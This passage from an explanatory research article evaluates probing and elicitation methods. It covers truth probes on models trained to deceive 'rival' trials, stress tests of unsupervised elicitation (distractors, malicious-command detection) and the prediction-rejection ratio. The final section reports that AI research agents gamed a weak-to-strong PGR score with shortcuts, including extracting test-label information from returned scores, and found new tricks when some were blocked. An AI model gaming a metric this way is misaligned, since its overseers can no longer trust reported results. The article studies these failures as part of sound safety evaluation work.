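| Trained with the same prompt | 1.000 | 0.080 | 1.00 | −0.84 |
| Trained with another prompt | 1.000 | 0.986 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Both probes score perfectly on held-out ally trials, so we can't use those scores to tell them apart. Across 14 prompts, probes trained separately for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while the single probe trained with another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Someone who retrained the probe for each prompt could mistake changes in the probe for changes in the model.

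The failures occurred mainly in later layers. In the models that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, ally-trained probes that failed at the last layer had reached 1.000 at earlier layers. Mallen and colleagues likewise found that probes on middle layers transferred better. But an early layer may contain only a copy of a fact from the prompt.

The main limitation of the experiment is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the model could have copied it. Jayabahu therefore tested a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of trial did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 at later layers, which suggests that the model computed the bit instead of copying it. However, no model deceived rivals reliably in this version.

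Reading the truth from a model's activations also doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Jayabahu added the direction found by the mixed-trained probe to the activations of the deceptive Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. A stronger intervention made Qwen2.5-14B answer truthfully on 57% of the rival trials where the bit was 1, but a general bias towards answering 1 could also explain this. The claim that a model "represents the truth" is therefore well supported only in the sense that a linear probe can extract the truth.

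### Stress tests for elicitation methods

Canavan and colleagues tested elicitation methods under conditions that standard benchmarks usually leave out. Some methods used unlabelled examples of a hard task, some used labelled examples of an easier task, and some used both. The study had three floors (two kinds of prompt, and random probes) and two ceilings that used correct labels for the hard task (prompts with labelled examples, and supervised probes).

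The first set of tests added distracting features to GSM8K problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to choose between. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt included a professor's random opinion. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense changed them by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it was more prominent in the activations.

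Naturally occurring features caused similar problems. LIAR is a collection of political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with prompts about factual accuracy, almost every method's predictions matched the labels for political leaning more closely than those for accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles of principal-component probes, but ensembles did not reliably solve the problem on other datasets.

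Another test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. In practice, nearly all the available training examples would be harmless. When 99% or 100% of them were, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70B Llama model but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Success on one model is therefore a poor guide to success on another, even within the same model family.

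The dataset contains a possible shortcut that makes even the score of 0.87 hard to interpret. According to Canavan and colleagues, 58% of the harmless sequences include at least one command written by a weaker model, while none of the malicious sequences do. A classifier that detected only this difference would rank a harmless and a malicious sequence correctly 58% of the time and tie them the other 42%, for an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 / 2 = 0.79. There is no evidence that the probe used this shortcut, but the score doesn't rule it out.

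Some methods picked up features that didn't help at all. In their summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers attribute low scores on the balanced command data to features such as answer length. Harmless and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that tracks length can't separate them.

Gap recovery is no help when a question has no correct answer. To test for overconfidence, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims such as whether a right should have legal protection. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

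relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / Var(all)

where M is the set of scores for the mathematical solutions and "all" is an equal mixture of mathematical and political scores. The value is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 1 if the political scores cluster around the average mathematical score. Every elicitation method stayed below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematical solutions. One prompting method, which repeatedly reused the model's own labels as examples, ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. A high G on the mathematical solutions would have given no hint of this.

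Canavan and colleagues report raw scores next to their floors and ceilings instead of combining them into one ratio. This suits their experiments because a distraction can affect the floor and ceiling too. Suppose the professor's opinion lowers the floor from 0.70 to 0.60, the probe from 0.80 to 0.70 and the ceiling from 0.90 to 0.80. G stays at 0.50, even though the probe gets ten more questions wrong per hundred. Readers can see this loss in the raw scores and can choose among the three floors.

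A ratio still makes it easier to compare tasks as different as GSM8K and the command data, as long as readers can also see the scores used to calculate it.

### What gap recovery can still test

Most of these failures came to light because researchers had correct answers and used them to test probes on unfamiliar data. Gap recovery works well for this purpose. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* uses a version of it to compare probes that predict how reliable a model's answers are. The method discards the most doubtful answers first and tracks the average quality of the rest. AUC is the area under the resulting curve:

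PRR = (AUC_probe − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random)

This measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), is gap recovery with random ordering as the floor and perfect ordering as the ceiling. The paper trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. These are some of the average results for short answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training data | Hidden-state probe, middle layer | Attention probe, two layers | Answer probability |
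|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different tasks | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.57 |

The two probes tie on familiar data, but the hidden-state probe does much better when the task changes. The last column, the probability that the model gives its own answer, needs no training and beats both probes on all unfamiliar data. If answer probability replaced random ordering as the floor, the hidden-state probe's gap recovery would fall from 0.06 / 0.43, or 0.14, on familiar data to −0.11 / 0.43, or −0.26, after the smallest shift, which shows where the probe stops being useful.

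These tests depend on a good measure of which answers are correct. On long answers, the hidden-state probe kept only 9% of its original PRR after the smallest shift when correctness was measured by an automatic factual-consistency score, but 42% when it was measured by another language model.

Tests with known answers are better at ruling probes out than at proving them reliable. A probe that follows a professor's random opinion on GSM8K is a poor candidate for questions that nobody can check. Passing shows only that a probe can handle the shifts in the test. We can be more confident in a probe with each different kind of shift it handles, especially if the shift separates truth from features that usually accompany it. But Canavan and colleagues point out that some uses allow no direct test, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. An inadequate method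 could fail there without anyone knowing. Their study doesn't cover models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

### When PGR becomes the target

A metric can become less informative when someone optimises it instead of only reporting it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to raise PGR as far as possible. The agents, all copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, proposed training methods, ran experiments and submitted predictions to a system that returned a PGR score. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

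Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used CCS to find labels that were probably right and gave those examples more weight in training. It then finetuned the student further and combined 16 versions of it. The 0.93 measures the whole procedure, so it doesn't show that a CCS probe alone can recover 93% of the gap.

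Some of the agents' high scores did not come from elicitation. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On coding problems, they ran the code against tests, or grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct. These methods used neither the weak supervisor's labels nor the strong model's knowledge. Some agents also extracted information about the test labels from the scores they received. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some of them, the agents found others. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

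Unlimited submissions also weaken the legitimate results. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents could use the test set to choose between methods and random seeds, so the highest score partly reflects selection. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, about ten over hundreds of hours.

Wen and colleagues included test questions from other sources or at higher difficulty levels, but on mathematics and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data still worked on those questions. If training and test data share a shortcut, a method that relies on it will appear to transfer.

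As a harder test, the researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to entirely new tasks, mathematics and coding, changing only settings such as the learning rate. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate on coding.

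Wen and colleagues also took a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task and tried it in Anthropic's training system, using Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score on held-out preference data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think a better way of reading the model's preferences might have helped, since they tried only a forced choice between two replies.
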